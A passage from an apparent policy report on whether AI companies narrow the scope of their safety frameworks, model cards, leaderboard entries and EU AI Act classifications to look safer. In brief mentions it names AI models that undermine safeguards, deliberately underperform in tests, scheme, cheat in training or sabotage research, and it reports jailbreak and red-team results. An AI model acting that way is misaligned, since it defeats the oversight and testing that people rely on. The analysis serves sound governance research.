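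To score well on many of the other criteria, a company must do something for every risk on its own list, such as publish a threat model, set a threshold or name a responsible executive. A shorter list makes these criteria easier to meet, and they make up about 30% of the total by the published weights. Suppose a company covers every risk but has done little work on manipulation, so it averages 25% on these criteria instead of 50%. Deleting manipulation from its framework would raise that average to 50% and add 7.5 points to its overall score. If its coverage score then fell from 75% to 50% and its justification score from 50% to zero, it would lose 3.75 points, leaving a net gain of 3.75.

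The gain from deleting a weakly handled risk depends on how much that risk lowers the average, and it might not show up on the researchers' coarse grading scale. A company would also lose more points by deleting loss of control than by deleting manipulation, because about 5% of the total is for safeguards against AI systems that act against their developers' wishes, and a company that ignores the subject gets almost none of it. Still, a narrow framework can score higher than a broad one. Meta's framework, which at the time did not mention loss of control, scored a point more than Google DeepMind's. Meta got 75% for describing how much harm it would tolerate from each risk it covered, compared with Google DeepMind's 10%.

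Nothing suggests that Meta or any other company shortened its list with this scoring sheet in mind, even though the sheet penalises a short list only lightly and may reward it.

### OpenAI's removal of persuasion

OpenAI's removal of persuasion is the clearest case of a company dropping a risk category. OpenAI tracked cybersecurity, CBRN threats, persuasion and model autonomy in the first version of its framework, labelled Beta, and graded each on a scale from low to critical. The second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), took effect in April of that year and has three tracked categories: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. If a model reaches the "High" level in a tracked category, OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it.

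OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework. It moved nuclear and radiological threats, along with several risks that had come under autonomy, to a new group of "research categories", for which it is still working out threat models and tests. The framework still lists those risks but no longer sets a level of capability at which they require safeguards. The new group also includes models that undermine their safeguards and models that deliberately underperform in tests, neither of which the old headings named.

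OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says the company now tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either instantaneous or irremediable. It says OpenAI will handle persuasion through its Model Spec (the published rules for how its models should behave), limits on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of influence operations.

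OpenAI did not say which of the five conditions persuasion failed, and Stelling and colleagues make the same complaint about all the risks it excludes. One can guess why persuasion failed. OpenAI counts a harm as severe only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or does economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Propaganda is much older than AI, usually works slowly, and rarely causes harm that anyone can measure in deaths, injuries or dollars. The conditions are sensible, but OpenAI published them in the same document that dropped persuasion, so they are weak evidence that it would have reached the same decision under a standard set in advance.

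Some outside experts praised the update's clearer categories and its attention to threats such as autonomous replication, while others criticized the removal of persuasion (Fortune, 2025). Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, was more concerned that OpenAI would no longer have to test fine-tuned versions of its models. He accused the company of "quietly reducing its safety commitments", but was glad that it had updated the framework at all.

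Removing persuasion apparently did little to lower OpenAI's scores from SaferAI, which gave the new version the highest combined score for coverage and justification. Stelling and colleagues list three changes from the Beta version that lowered OpenAI's scores, and the removal of persuasion is not one of them. OpenAI dropped its safety drills, dropped a programme for finding "unknown unknowns" (risks that nobody had yet listed), and added a clause that lets it relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

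That last change is evidence that the company was not trying to improve its score. No company in the study scored above 10% for committing to look for new types of risk before release, so a company that wanted a better rating would have kept a programme that almost none of its rivals had. There is also no evidence that any scorecard influenced OpenAI's decision on persuasion.

### Companies that lengthened their lists

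Google DeepMind, by contrast, added harmful manipulation to its framework. Version 3.1, from April 2026, also covers misalignment, meaning models that pursue aims their developers did not intend. The Future of Life Institute counts both additions as progress. But Stelling and colleagues found that the previous revision, version 3.0, had made the thresholds vaguer, which a count of the headings would not show. Version 2.0 set a threshold for AI that could speed up AI research to, for example, twice its 2020–2024 rate, while version 3.0 refers only to "substantially accelerating from historical rates". The company also merged two cyber thresholds into one and removed their numerical benchmarks.

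In April 2026, Meta replaced its 2025 framework with a longer one that added loss of control. Meta also named radiological and nuclear threats as an emerging field to study. Its score rose in the next edition of the AI Safety Index, and the institute praised the fuller account of how Meta identifies risks, but the published averages don't show how much that account helped the score.

The risks Anthropic lists vary between its documents. Cyberattacks have long been the main gap in its Responsible Scaling Policy. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* points out that the October 2024 version called for "significant investigation" of cyber operations instead of setting a threshold for them. Stelling and colleagues scored the May 2025 version and found it particularly weak on why Anthropic had given cyber operations a lower priority. In version 3.2, from April 2026, Anthropic set thresholds for CBRN weapons,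 sabotage by AI systems and automated research, but still not for cyberattacks.

Anthropic covers two levels of cyber risk, as well as harmful manipulation, in a Frontier Compliance Framework that is separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). This is why the Index could list "RSP Decisions not applicable" for a model that Anthropic had tested extensively for hacking skills. Anthropic says the two documents deal with different degrees of harm. The compliance framework starts at more than 50 deaths in one incident or $1 billion in damage, whereas the RSP is for the most extreme outcomes, such as threats to human survival. That is a defensible reason for the split, but the compliance framework applies mainly to models that Anthropic has released to outsiders, and only to some of its internal uses.

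Anthropic left cyberattacks out of its Responsible Scaling Policy but still acted on the risk. Its Mythos model found thousands of unknown flaws in widely used software and wrote working attacks on them, and Anthropic restricted access to the model. A rater who scored only the Responsible Scaling Policy would still record a gap. Stelling and colleagues scored only that policy because they considered it the more comprehensive of the two documents.

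Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. Version 3.0, of February 2026, removed the promise to pause unilaterally. This weakened Anthropic's commitments on how it would respond to risks but did not shorten its list of risks. Stelling and colleagues note that the company gave extensive public reasons for the change. Anthropic publishes marked-up comparisons for most of its smaller revisions but lists none for version 3.0. The policy had reached version 3.4 by July 2026 (Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy*, 2026).

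Legal requirements are a more likely cause of these additions than scorecards. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice must always assess the risks of CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation, and Anthropic's compliance framework covers exactly these four. The Future of Life Institute observes that companies published fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. No comparable evidence connects the additions to a rating, though the timing doesn't prove that legal requirements caused them.

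xAI had not updated its August 2025 framework when the institute collected its evidence in June 2026. The framework covers malicious use and loss of control but, as Stelling and colleagues complain, omits persuasion and automated AI research without giving a reason. The December 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's index called it "narrow in risk coverage". Within that narrow range, xAI published one of the most detailed threat models in the industry, for chemical and biological weapons. It broke an attack down into steps at which its systems should refuse to help, and named the outside organisations it had worked with. That is what an honest decision to concentrate on the worst risks might look like, but xAI has not said that it made one.

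Companies that list the same risk category may still cover different harms. For example, an AI-assisted attack on a power grid that caused $5 billion in damage and no deaths would be a catastrophe under xAI's definition and a systemic risk under Anthropic's compliance framework, but it would fall far short of what OpenAI calls severe harm.

### The reasons for a short list

Companies can make a good case for leaving risks out. Safety staff and testing time are limited, and OpenAI described its update as "a sharper focus on the specific risks that matter most". Thresholds also need tests, and a promise to act when a model's power to manipulate people reaches a "critical" level commits a company to very little if nobody knows how to measure that power. A company may also cover an omitted risk in another policy, as Anthropic does with cyberattacks.

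Cohere makes the argument about measurement more openly than any other company. It excludes radiological and nuclear risks, as well as autonomy and self-replication, because studies of them are "limited in their methodological maturity and transparency" and often lack a clear account of how the harm would occur. Stelling and colleagues scored Cohere 10% for justifying these exclusions, since it did not explain how it reached the decision or what evidence would change it. But they gave it 75%, the highest score in the study, for ranking the risks it does consider by likelihood and severity. Cohere seems to have thought about its priorities more systematically than most companies, and to have excluded more risks as a result.

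Difficulty measuring a risk is not a strong reason to leave it out of a framework. It makes the risk harder to manage but no less likely, and a company that waits for a reliable test may get its first warning from an incident. Google DeepMind and Anthropic have both included manipulation while describing their approach to it as exploratory, so a company can list a risk before it has a finished test. OpenAI could likewise have put persuasion in its research categories, alongside other risks that it can't yet measure well, and it didn't explain why it left persuasion out of them.

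The strength of the argument about other policies depends on what those policies require. OpenAI's rules on persuasion apply to how its models behave and what customers do with them. In its announcement, OpenAI did not commit to holding back a model that proved too persuasive, though it would have to hold back one that reached the "High" level for biological weapons without adequate safeguards. Anthropic's compliance framework, by contrast, has its own risk levels for cyberattacks and sets out what the company must demonstrate at each. Moving a risk to another document therefore changed the company's obligations much less at Anthropic than at OpenAI.

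A framework that lists more risks isn't always safer. Stelling and colleagues assess whether a commitment is present, not how good it is, so a company could raise its coverage score by adding a heading with an exploratory threshold that no model will ever reach. In the AI Safety Index, where reviewers use their own judgement, Google DeepMind got a C for its safety framework and OpenAI got a C+, even though OpenAI's leaves out manipulation.

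Companies also have a legal reason, unrelated to ratings, to keep their lists of risks short. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that detailed commitments may expose a company to liability, and California can fine a developer for violating its own framework. A cautious lawyer would therefore advise a company against promising to control a risk that nobody can measure.

### Uses that companies ban

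OpenAI responded to the risk of persuasion partly by restricting political campaigning with its products. A ban like this can remove a use from risk assessment, because a company that assesses intended uses has little reason to examine one it forbids. Meta, for example, starts its assessment of a new model by setting out its release plan and the model's intended uses.

If a company assesses only declared uses, it can miss the risk from uses it has banned. Suppose it bans a sector in which it has 50 customers. Forty leave, and ten carry on but describe their work as something else. The ban has cut the use by four-fifths, a real improvement, but declared use has fallen to zero, so nobody is examining the risk from the remaining ten. Political persuasion partly fits this pattern. OpenAI investigates influence operations and regularly reports on malicious uses of its products that it has disrupted,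 so it clearly does not expect its rules to stop them all, but it is still looking for them.

Military use is a better test because several companies restricted it and later changed their policies. The table uses dates collected by the Future of Life Institute.

| Company | Earlier rule | Change | Later military work |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No "military and warfare" uses | Dropped the rule in January 2024, but kept a ban on developing or using weapons | Anti-drone systems with the arms maker Anduril (December 2024); a $200 million Pentagon contract (June 2025) |
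| Meta | No military, warfare or espionage uses of its Llama models | Made an exception in November 2024 for US agencies, their contractors and four allied countries; extended it to NATO and others in September 2025 | Battlefield headsets with Anduril |
| Google | No weapons, and no surveillance that violates international norms (2018) | Removed the pledge in February 2025 | Gemini on the Pentagon's classified networks (agreement reported May 2026) |

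The institute says that Anthropic reversed a ban too, but its timeline for the company doesn't date any earlier ban. The timeline begins in November 2024, with a partnership to supply American defence and intelligence agencies. xAI and Mistral have openly sought defence work.

Google's record comes closest to showing military work that continued under a restriction. While its pledge was in force, Google shared a $1.2 billion contract to provide cloud and AI services to Israel's government and military, and won a place on a $9 billion Pentagon cloud contract. This did not necessarily break the pledge, which ruled out weapons and some surveillance but not military customers. Anyone who read the pledge as a ban on military business would have badly misjudged what Google was doing. For OpenAI and Meta, the timeline lists no military use that broke their rules while those were in force. Meta would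 have struggled to detect any, since people can download Llama and run it on their own computers. A company could leave a known military use out of a risk assessment because its policy bans that use, but the public record contains no clear case of this.

The reversals are also poor evidence of scope gaming. All three companies in the table relaxed their rules before the Index had an indicator for military use. Lifting a ban gives a rater more to criticise, so a company that cared mainly about its score would have kept the ban. Military contracts are a more obvious motive. Google and OpenAI have given political reasons, such as the need for democracies to lead in AI and hostile states' growing use of it. Google's original pledge followed a protest in which thousands of employees demanded that it leave a Pentagon drone project.

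After the bans ended, companies did not add military use to their safety frameworks as a risk category. The frameworks that the institute compared cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, but none has a category for harm that an authorised military customer causes with the model. Companies instead put limits on military use, such as Anthropic's on surveillance and autonomous weapons, in usage policies and contracts. After public criticism of its February 2026 agreement with the Pentagon, OpenAI added a term that its system "shall not be intentionally used" for domestic surveillance of Americans. An outsider could not identify a breach of that term without knowing both what the military did with the system and what it intended.

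## Which models and tests are missing from the published safety record?

A company can list a risk in its framework and still publish nothing about how a particular model performs on it. Companies normally report their tests in a model card, which some call a system card. No company writes a full report on everything it builds, so each decides which releases need one. The decision often depends on whether the company calls the release a flagship or a minor model, a preview or a general release, a new model or an update. A model that only the company's staff use may get no report.

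### GPT-4.1 and the word "frontier"

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card. Kahn and Nolan reported in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (2025) that OpenAI called GPT-4.1 "not a frontier model" because the company's reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, did better on many benchmarks. OpenAI published a safety report for o3 and o4-mini.

A company can reasonably argue that if it has tested its strongest model and found it safe enough to release, a weaker one is less likely to cross a danger threshold, and its testers' time is better used elsewhere. But OpenAI advertised GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o, whose safety evaluation had found some risks below the company's limits. Without a safety report on GPT-4.1, outsiders couldn't tell whether it had exceeded those limits.

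When CyberScoop asked about this for *Outside experts pick up the slack on safety testing*, an OpenAI spokesperson pointed to two policies. One was the company's updated framework, which covers a release with "a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold" if an existing safeguards report doesn't address the risk. The other was a 2023 statement that gave priority to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". OpenAI itself decides whether a model meets either description. Under the 2023 statement, a model slightly less powerful than the best one can go without a report, however many people use it. A month after the release, GPT-4.1 mini became the default model for all ChatGPT users, including those on the free plan.

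A weaker model can also have weaker safeguards. SplxAI, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them, set up GPT-4.1 as a financial adviser with the same instructions it had used for GPT-4o. In more than 1,000 simulated cases, GPT-4.1 was three times as likely as GPT-4o to stray off topic and allow deliberate misuse. New instructions improved the results, but took SplxAI's staff four or five hours to write. SplxAI has a commercial interest in finding such problems. Its test also covered only one kind of chatbot, so the factor of three may not hold for others.

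OpenAI later published some results for GPT-4.1 on a website of safety scores that it opened in May 2025 (eWeek, *OpenAI Launches GPT-4.1 in ChatGPT, Responding to Strong User Demand*, 2025). The model scored 0.99 for refusing harmful requests and 0.96 against human-written jailbreaks (prompts meant to get round a model's safeguards). On StrongReject, an academic set of jailbreaks, it scored only 0.23, lower than o3 or GPT-4o mini. The scores that eWeek lists cover refusals, jailbreaks and factual accuracy, but not whether the model could help someone build a biological weapon or break into a network, which is the main question a frontier system card addresses.

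Nothing suggests that OpenAI withheld the card to protect a rating. Steven Adler, the former OpenAI researcher who had criticised its framework update, accepted that people could disagree about whether fine-tuned models need testing, but he wanted the company to be clearer that it had backed away from an earlier commitment.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro and the word "preview"

Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025, saying that it led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins", but published no model card with it (Fortune, 2025). A six-page card followed three weeks later. Google called the model a preview and promised a fuller report once the final version of the "model family" was available to everyone. People could already use the preview through two Google products, and Google was offering it widely to American college students.

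Google could not easily have argued, as OpenAI had, that its model was behind the frontier, because its own announcement called the model "state-of-the-art on a wide range of benchmarks". Transformer, a publication about AI policy, pointed this out and concluded that the company's public pledges clearly covered the model. Google called any suggestion that it had broken the pledges "inaccurate".

Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called the card "meager." He said Google might not have finished its safety tests, or might have been holding the results until every user had the model. Outsiders could not tell whether people were using an inadequately tested model or the document was only late. A company has a fair reason to wait, since a preview may change before the final version and make the report out of date, but people using the preview are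 exposed to its risks in the meantime.

A longer report appeared in late June. That August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter accusing Google of a breach of trust (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). They asked the company to define deployment as the moment the public can first use a model, to publish its reports on a set timetable, and to name its outside testers. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that Gemini 2.5's testers included the UK AI Security Institute.

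The definition of "release" still matters, because companies continue to release models in stages. OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 on 26 June 2026 and released it to the public in July. A rule that requires a report "at release" has to specify which date counts.

### Two late cards from xAI

xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 with no model card (Nolan, 2025, *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*). xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) carries the date 20 August, more than a month later. It was the company's first, according to AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, so for xAI a missing card was normal practice up to then. xAI could hardly have called Grok 4 a minor model either, since the card claims "new state-of-the-art performance" for it.

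The same thing happened a year later, with a shorter delay. The company, by then trading as SpaceXAI, launched Grok 4.5 on 8 July 2026 and presented it as its smartest model yet (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026). SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) is dated 14 July and was revised on 20 July. By then California's SB 53 required large developers to publish a summary of their risk assessments "before, or concurrently with, deploying a new frontier model". The Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that SpaceXAI may have broken the law by not publishing a report at launch, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #77*.

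Whether SB 53 covers Grok 4.5 depends partly on how much computing went into training it. If it does, this case is easier to judge than those of 2025, because the law sets the deadline and SpaceXAI would struggle to call the model an update after describing it as the first release of a new family. The company kept Grok 4.5 out of its consumer apps at first, but programmers could use it through the coding tool Cursor on every plan, so the release was much more than a private trial.

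### A new model or an update

SB 53 also requires a report for a "substantially modified version" of an existing frontier model, which leaves room for disagreement about smaller changes. OpenAI documented GPT-5.1 in an addendum to an earlier system card. The addendum updated the "baseline safety metrics", and OpenAI had recently added tests for mental health emergencies and emotional dependence on the chatbot. In May 2026 OpenAI published *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), a separate document for a variant of its flagship. OpenAI therefore had no lasting policy of leaving secondary models undocumented, as it did with GPT-4.1.

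An update can have its own report and still rely on tests of an older model. Google refers readers of its Gemini 3.1 Pro card to its Gemini 3 Pro report for more detail on the evaluations. The problem is clearer with human uplift trials, which compare how well people perform a dangerous task with and without the AI. The Future of Life Institute found no such trial for any of the nine flagship models in its Summer 2026 index. Anthropic had run them for Claude Opus 4.6 but not for Opus 4.7. OpenAI had not mentioned a randomised one since GPT-5. An outside laboratory had run one that included Gemini 2.5 Pro.

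Small improvements add up, even though running a new trial for each one would be wasteful. If five updates each make a model 10% better at a dangerous task, and the company judges each change too small to justify a new trial, the final version is 61% better at that task than the one the company tested.

### Which dangers each company reported testing

For the Summer 2026 index, the institute's staff recorded which dangerous capabilities each company had reported testing in its flagship model.

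| Danger | Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Meta, Muse Spark | xAI, Grok 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cyberattacks | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Automated AI research | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | None reported |
| Scheming and misalignment | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Deception and sycophancy only |
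| Manipulation | Yes | None reported | Yes | None reported | Only as part of the deception tests |

The staff found no risk assessment with any detail from DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud or Mistral. Z.ai had published a score of 43.2% on CyberGym, a test of finding flaws in real software, but it presented the score as a measure of the model's ability, and the institute did not count it as a risk assessment.

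Two companies can both report testing for a danger but do very different amounts of work. For cyberattacks, xAI reported results on two benchmarks. OpenAI reported hacking exercises, 15 simulated networks, and attempts to find flaws in widely used software that its makers had hardened against attack. It also let three outside organisations run their own tests. A rater who only counted the dangers tested would give both companies the same credit.

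The tests missing from OpenAI's and xAI's records are mostly for risks their frameworks leave out. OpenAI had dropped persuasion as a risk category, and xAI's framework never included automated AI research. Anthropic, by contrast, tested whether its model could run a voter-suppression campaign even though its Responsible Scaling Policy required no decision about manipulation. When a company leaves a risk out of both its framework and its tests, its grade in the Index can be lowered twice, once for each. This doesn't seem to have hurt OpenAI's grade much. Two reviewers considered its risk coverage the broadest of all, although Anthropic and Google DeepMind had tested for manipulation and OpenAI had not reported doing so.

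xAI got a D− for risk assessment, and one reviewer complained of "gaping holes", including the lack of any data on AI research. The grade was for Grok 4.1, a model from November 2025. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) is dated 7 April, almost two months before the institute stopped collecting evidence.

SpaceXAI has since reported tests of Grok 4.5's ability to do AI research. It used 29 tasks that its own engineers face, such as debugging the systems that train new models and working out when a model is cheating in training. A safety rater would want these results, but SpaceXAI presents them as a strength. It says the card's main purpose is to set out what the model can do, and it counts "enabling AI research" among the legitimate uses it wants to preserve. By the standard the institute applied to Z.ai's CyberGym score, these tests might not count as risk assessment.

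An empty cell in the table means the company reported no test, though it may have run one privately. OpenAI told the institute that some findings by outside evaluators stay internal, partly because government testers prefer it. It also said that it has the final say over what goes into its system cards. Google DeepMind has the final say over its cards too. The institute found no mention of an independent review of the companies' own safety evaluations for any of the nine flagship models.

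Readers can seldom check published results against a second source. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) gathered about 100,000 results for 5,816 models and found that only one party had reported results for 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the paper's 5% threshold in about half the cases. Differences in test settings could produce such gaps without anyone picking the better number, but 96.5% of the results lacked at least one of the basic settings needed to repeat the test.

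### The companies that did not answer

The institute emailed its survey to all nine companies on 20 April 2026. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered, but Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not. It was the first time xAI had not answered since the index's first edition.

The five companies that answered also have the five highest overall scores. Safer companies may be more willing to answer, but answering also gives reviewers evidence they would otherwise lack, for example about unpublished whistleblowing policies. Alibaba Cloud didn't answer but scored 0.87 overall, just below Z.ai, which answered and scored 0.88.

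Z.ai admitted in its answers that it had commissioned no outside safety testing before releasing its model. The institute could record only that Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral had not mentioned any. All four got an F for risk assessment. The reviewers in effect treated silence like the worst possible answer, as Grossman's buyers do, so Z.ai's candor earned it no better a grade in that domain than the others' silence.

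Some of the survey's questions were about the use of models inside the company, which public documents contain little information about. OpenAI disclosed that outsiders finished testing GPT-5.5 only after OpenAI's own staff were already using it widely. The institute recorded that outside testing of Muse Spark was complete before broad internal use. There is no comparable information for xAI.

### Models that outsiders cannot use

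The Index's evidence on dangerous capabilities comes mainly from public models. Axios reported in November 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI have models far more powerful than their public ones. If so, the risk assessment grades of the Index's highest-ranked companies are based mainly on models much less capable than their best ones.

The gap was already visible in the summer, when the Index rated Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic described that model as less capable than Claude Mythos Preview, which it had released only to selected users. Mythos at least had outside users and some published research about its abilities, while a model used only inside the company may have neither. SB 53 requires developers to publish a report when they deploy a model, so it doesn't clearly cover one that only employees use.

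Keeping a dangerous model in-house is often the right decision because it protects the public from misuse, and releasing the model just to have it rated would be absurd. But thieves could still steal the model, or it could sabotage research that staff assign it. Suppose a company's public model would score 80 for safety and its internal one 40. A scorecard that rates only the public model would show 80 even if the internal model got worse, although the company had done nothing to mislead anyone.

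In August 2026, Anthropic published a risk report that covered an unreleased system called Model 2, which SiliconANGLE reported under the headline *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). A company that published nothing about its internal models would have avoided that bad publicity. Google DeepMind has extended its safety framework to internal deployment, which commits it to examining such models, but outsiders won't learn what it finds unless it discloses the results.

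### Private variants on a leaderboard

The best measurements of what a company can gain by choosing which models to show come from Chatbot Arena, a capability ranking now called Arena. Its users put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer, and the votes determine each model's rating. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) examined about two million of these comparisons and found that a few companies could test many versions privately and publish only the score they preferred. Meta tested 27 private variants before releasing Llama 4.

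Choosing the best of many scores raises a rating even if the variants are equally good, because each score depends partly on luck. If luck typically moves a rating by 8 points (one standard deviation), the best of 27 identical entries will on average score about 16 points too high. Singh and colleagues tried this on a small scale by entering two identical copies of a model, which finished 17 points apart. Two different versions of a larger model finished 38 points apart. Some of that 38-point gap may reflect a real difference in quality, and a company that releases the better version has also improved its product. With Llama 4, however, Meta entered a version tuned for conversation on the leaderboard and released a different one.

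Private testing also helped companies by giving them more data on what Arena's users like. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google had received 19.2% of all the leaderboard's data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 models with downloadable weights had together received 29.7%. In their experiments, training on such data improved results on Arena-style questions by up to 112% in relative terms.

The leaderboard's operators disputed the paper's accuracy. They said that any developer could submit more models, and that one company's testing more often did not make the ranking unfair to the rest. Singh and colleagues had proposed limiting private variants and banning the withdrawal of scores. The operators saw no sense in publishing scores for models that the public couldn't use, but said they would change how they chose models for each contest. They had already tightened their policies after the Llama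 4 episode, and said Meta should have made clearer that its entry was a customised model. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, but that would not explain why two identical entries got different scores.

All of this concerns how well models please users, and no comparable measurement exists for safety scores. The leaderboard affects a safety scorecard indirectly, because the Future of Life Institute uses the rankings to help decide which companies to grade. DeepSeek had no model near the top when the institute chose companies for the Summer 2026 edition, but the institute kept it in for one more edition as an exception.

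A company could use the same method on safety tests by running them on many versions of a model and reporting only the safest result. The institute records whether each company released the same version that went through its final round of safety tests, which would help to catch this. Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Z.ai did. Google DeepMind changed Gemini 3.1 Pro after the tests but described the changes. This check would expose a company that tested one version and released another, as Meta did on the leaderboard, but not a company that tested 27 versions and released the one that scored best by luck.

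## Can an AI provider put its own system in a lower legal risk tier?

Under the EU's AI Act, the provider of an AI system, meaning the company that develops it and supplies it under its own name, initially decides whether the system is "high-risk", and that decision stands until an authority disagrees. Providers of high-risk systems must, among other things, run a risk management system, check training data for bias and test the system before sale. A provider that decides its system is not high-risk can skip these duties without anyone's permission, and its customers avoid the duties that the Act places on organisations using high-risk systems.

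A 2026 amendment postponed these rules until at least December 2027, so there is no record yet of how providers use their discretion. The evidence is mainly the law itself, draft guidance on how to read it, and one early attempt to classify real systems.

### From intended purpose to high risk

Some systems are high-risk because they are safety components of products, such as medical devices, that already need an outside safety check. Others are high-risk because their use appears in Annex III of the Act, a closed list covering eight areas, including biometrics, critical infrastructure, employment and the courts. A use that isn't on the list can't be high-risk on this second ground, however harmful it might be, unless the European Commission adds it.

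Whether Annex III covers a system depends on the system's intended purpose. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, defines this as the use that the provider intends, as specified in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation, so misuse falls outside it even if the provider could have foreseen it. Software that assesses the credit of companies from their balance sheets is therefore not high-risk, while similar software for assessing individuals is.

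The provider writes all the documents that define the intended purpose, but it writes them for different readers, and its lawyers may want to exclude high-risk uses that its sales staff want to advertise. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a sentence in the terms of service that rules out high-risk uses is not enough if the provider's examples or marketing promote them. If a provider presents its system as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will treat the intended purpose as including them, much as SaferAI's zero rule counts silence against the provider.

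The Commission took comments on the draft until 23 July 2026. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

Intended purpose also matters for safety components. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, a component has a safety function if the provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Components that serve only convenience or performance do not count. The regulation also covers any component whose failure would endanger health and safety, whatever its stated purpose, so a provider could not exclude a braking aid just by describing it as a comfort feature. The same test applies to safety components in critical infrastructure, because Annex III includes them, but Annex III has no equivalent test for uses such as recruitment.

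### The exemptions in Article 6(3)

A provider whose system appears in Annex III can still exempt it under Article 6(3), but only if the system performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of work a person has already completed, detects departures from past patterns of decisions, or prepares for an assessment. Sorting school applications by the year group applied for is a narrow procedural task. Checking a teacher's past grades for inconsistencies counts as detecting departures from past patterns, but the system may not replace or influence the teacher's assessment without proper human review.

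A system needs to meet only one of these conditions to be exempt. The European Commission says that the provider does not have to assess separately whether the system poses a significant risk, and accepts that some risk may remain. The exemption depends on the kind of task, on the theory that a system doing only such a task won't materially influence anyone's decision. That makes the rule easy to apply, but it also gives the provider a reason to make the task sound as minor as possible. The Commission responds that providers must interpret the conditions narrowly, because they are exceptions to rules that protect people's rights.

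A provider cannot claim an exemption if its system profiles people. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their health, reliability or performance at work. Grouping people by age or height does not necessarily count as profiling, because it involves no prediction or judgement. In one of the Commission's examples, an employer uses a system to check whether its recruiters have departed from past hiring patterns. The system could otherwise qualify for an exemption, but it does not because it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics.

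### One CV tool under two descriptions

Suppose a provider sells a tool that reads job applications, scores each applicant and shows the recruiter the top five. Its brochure says the tool "ranks candidates". Without changing the software, the provider changes this wording to "prepares applications for human review" and claims the exemption for preparatory tasks.

| What the tool does | Provider's description | Likely tier under the Commission's draft |
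|---|---|---|
| Scores applicants and shows the best five | Ranks candidates | High-risk |
| Scores applicants and shows the best five | Prepares applications for human review | High-risk |
| Converts CVs to one format and sorts degrees into standard categories | Prepares applications for human review | Exempt |
| Converts CVs and hides those it considers less useful | Prepares applications for human review | High-risk |

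Only the first description of the ranking tool would be valid. The European Commission counts a task as preparatory if it supplies general information or organizes the material before the assessment begins. A tool that scores or ranks applicants is already assessing them. The bar on profiling would probably also rule out the new description, because the tool uses personal data to predict how well someone would do a job.

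According to the Commission, the tool is still high-risk if a recruiter makes the final choice, because human involvement does not change what the tool is for, and high-risk systems must have human oversight anyway. Under New York City's hiring law, by contrast, coverage depends on how much weight the employer gives to the tool's output. The provider also could not avoid the high-risk tier by selling the tool as two products, one that converts CVs and one that scores them. If the parts work together to influence a hiring decision, the Commission assesses them as a single system.

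A provider that removes the scoring, so that the tool only converts formats, has a good claim to the exemption. This isn't scope gaming, because the tool can no longer put an applicant at the bottom of a list. The recruiter may well buy a separate ranking tool from another company, but that tool would itself be high-risk.

Ranking is easy to classify because the Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*, names CV-sorting software as a high-risk use. Tools that write job descriptions are harder to classify. The draft exempts a tool that turns a recruiter's list of tasks and required skills into text, but not one that determines the required skills itself. A provider could add that feature in an update without changing its marketing, and an outsider who read only the marketing would not know that the system had moved up a tier.

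The law firm McCann FitzGerald writes in *Employment Spotlight* that many organisations have looked to Article 6(3) as a possible way out of the high-risk tier, and concludes that the draft offers them limited relief. This is some evidence that organisations want a lower tier, but it isn't evidence of gaming, because a company with a harmless scheduling tool also has good reason to check whether an exemption applies.

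### What the provider must write down and register

A provider that exempts its own system has to document its reasons before putting the system on the market. According to the European Commission, the document should state the system's intended purpose, explain why the system falls under Annex III, say which exemption applies and why, and explain why the system does not profile anyone. The provider doesn't have to publish the document but must hand it over if a national authority asks.

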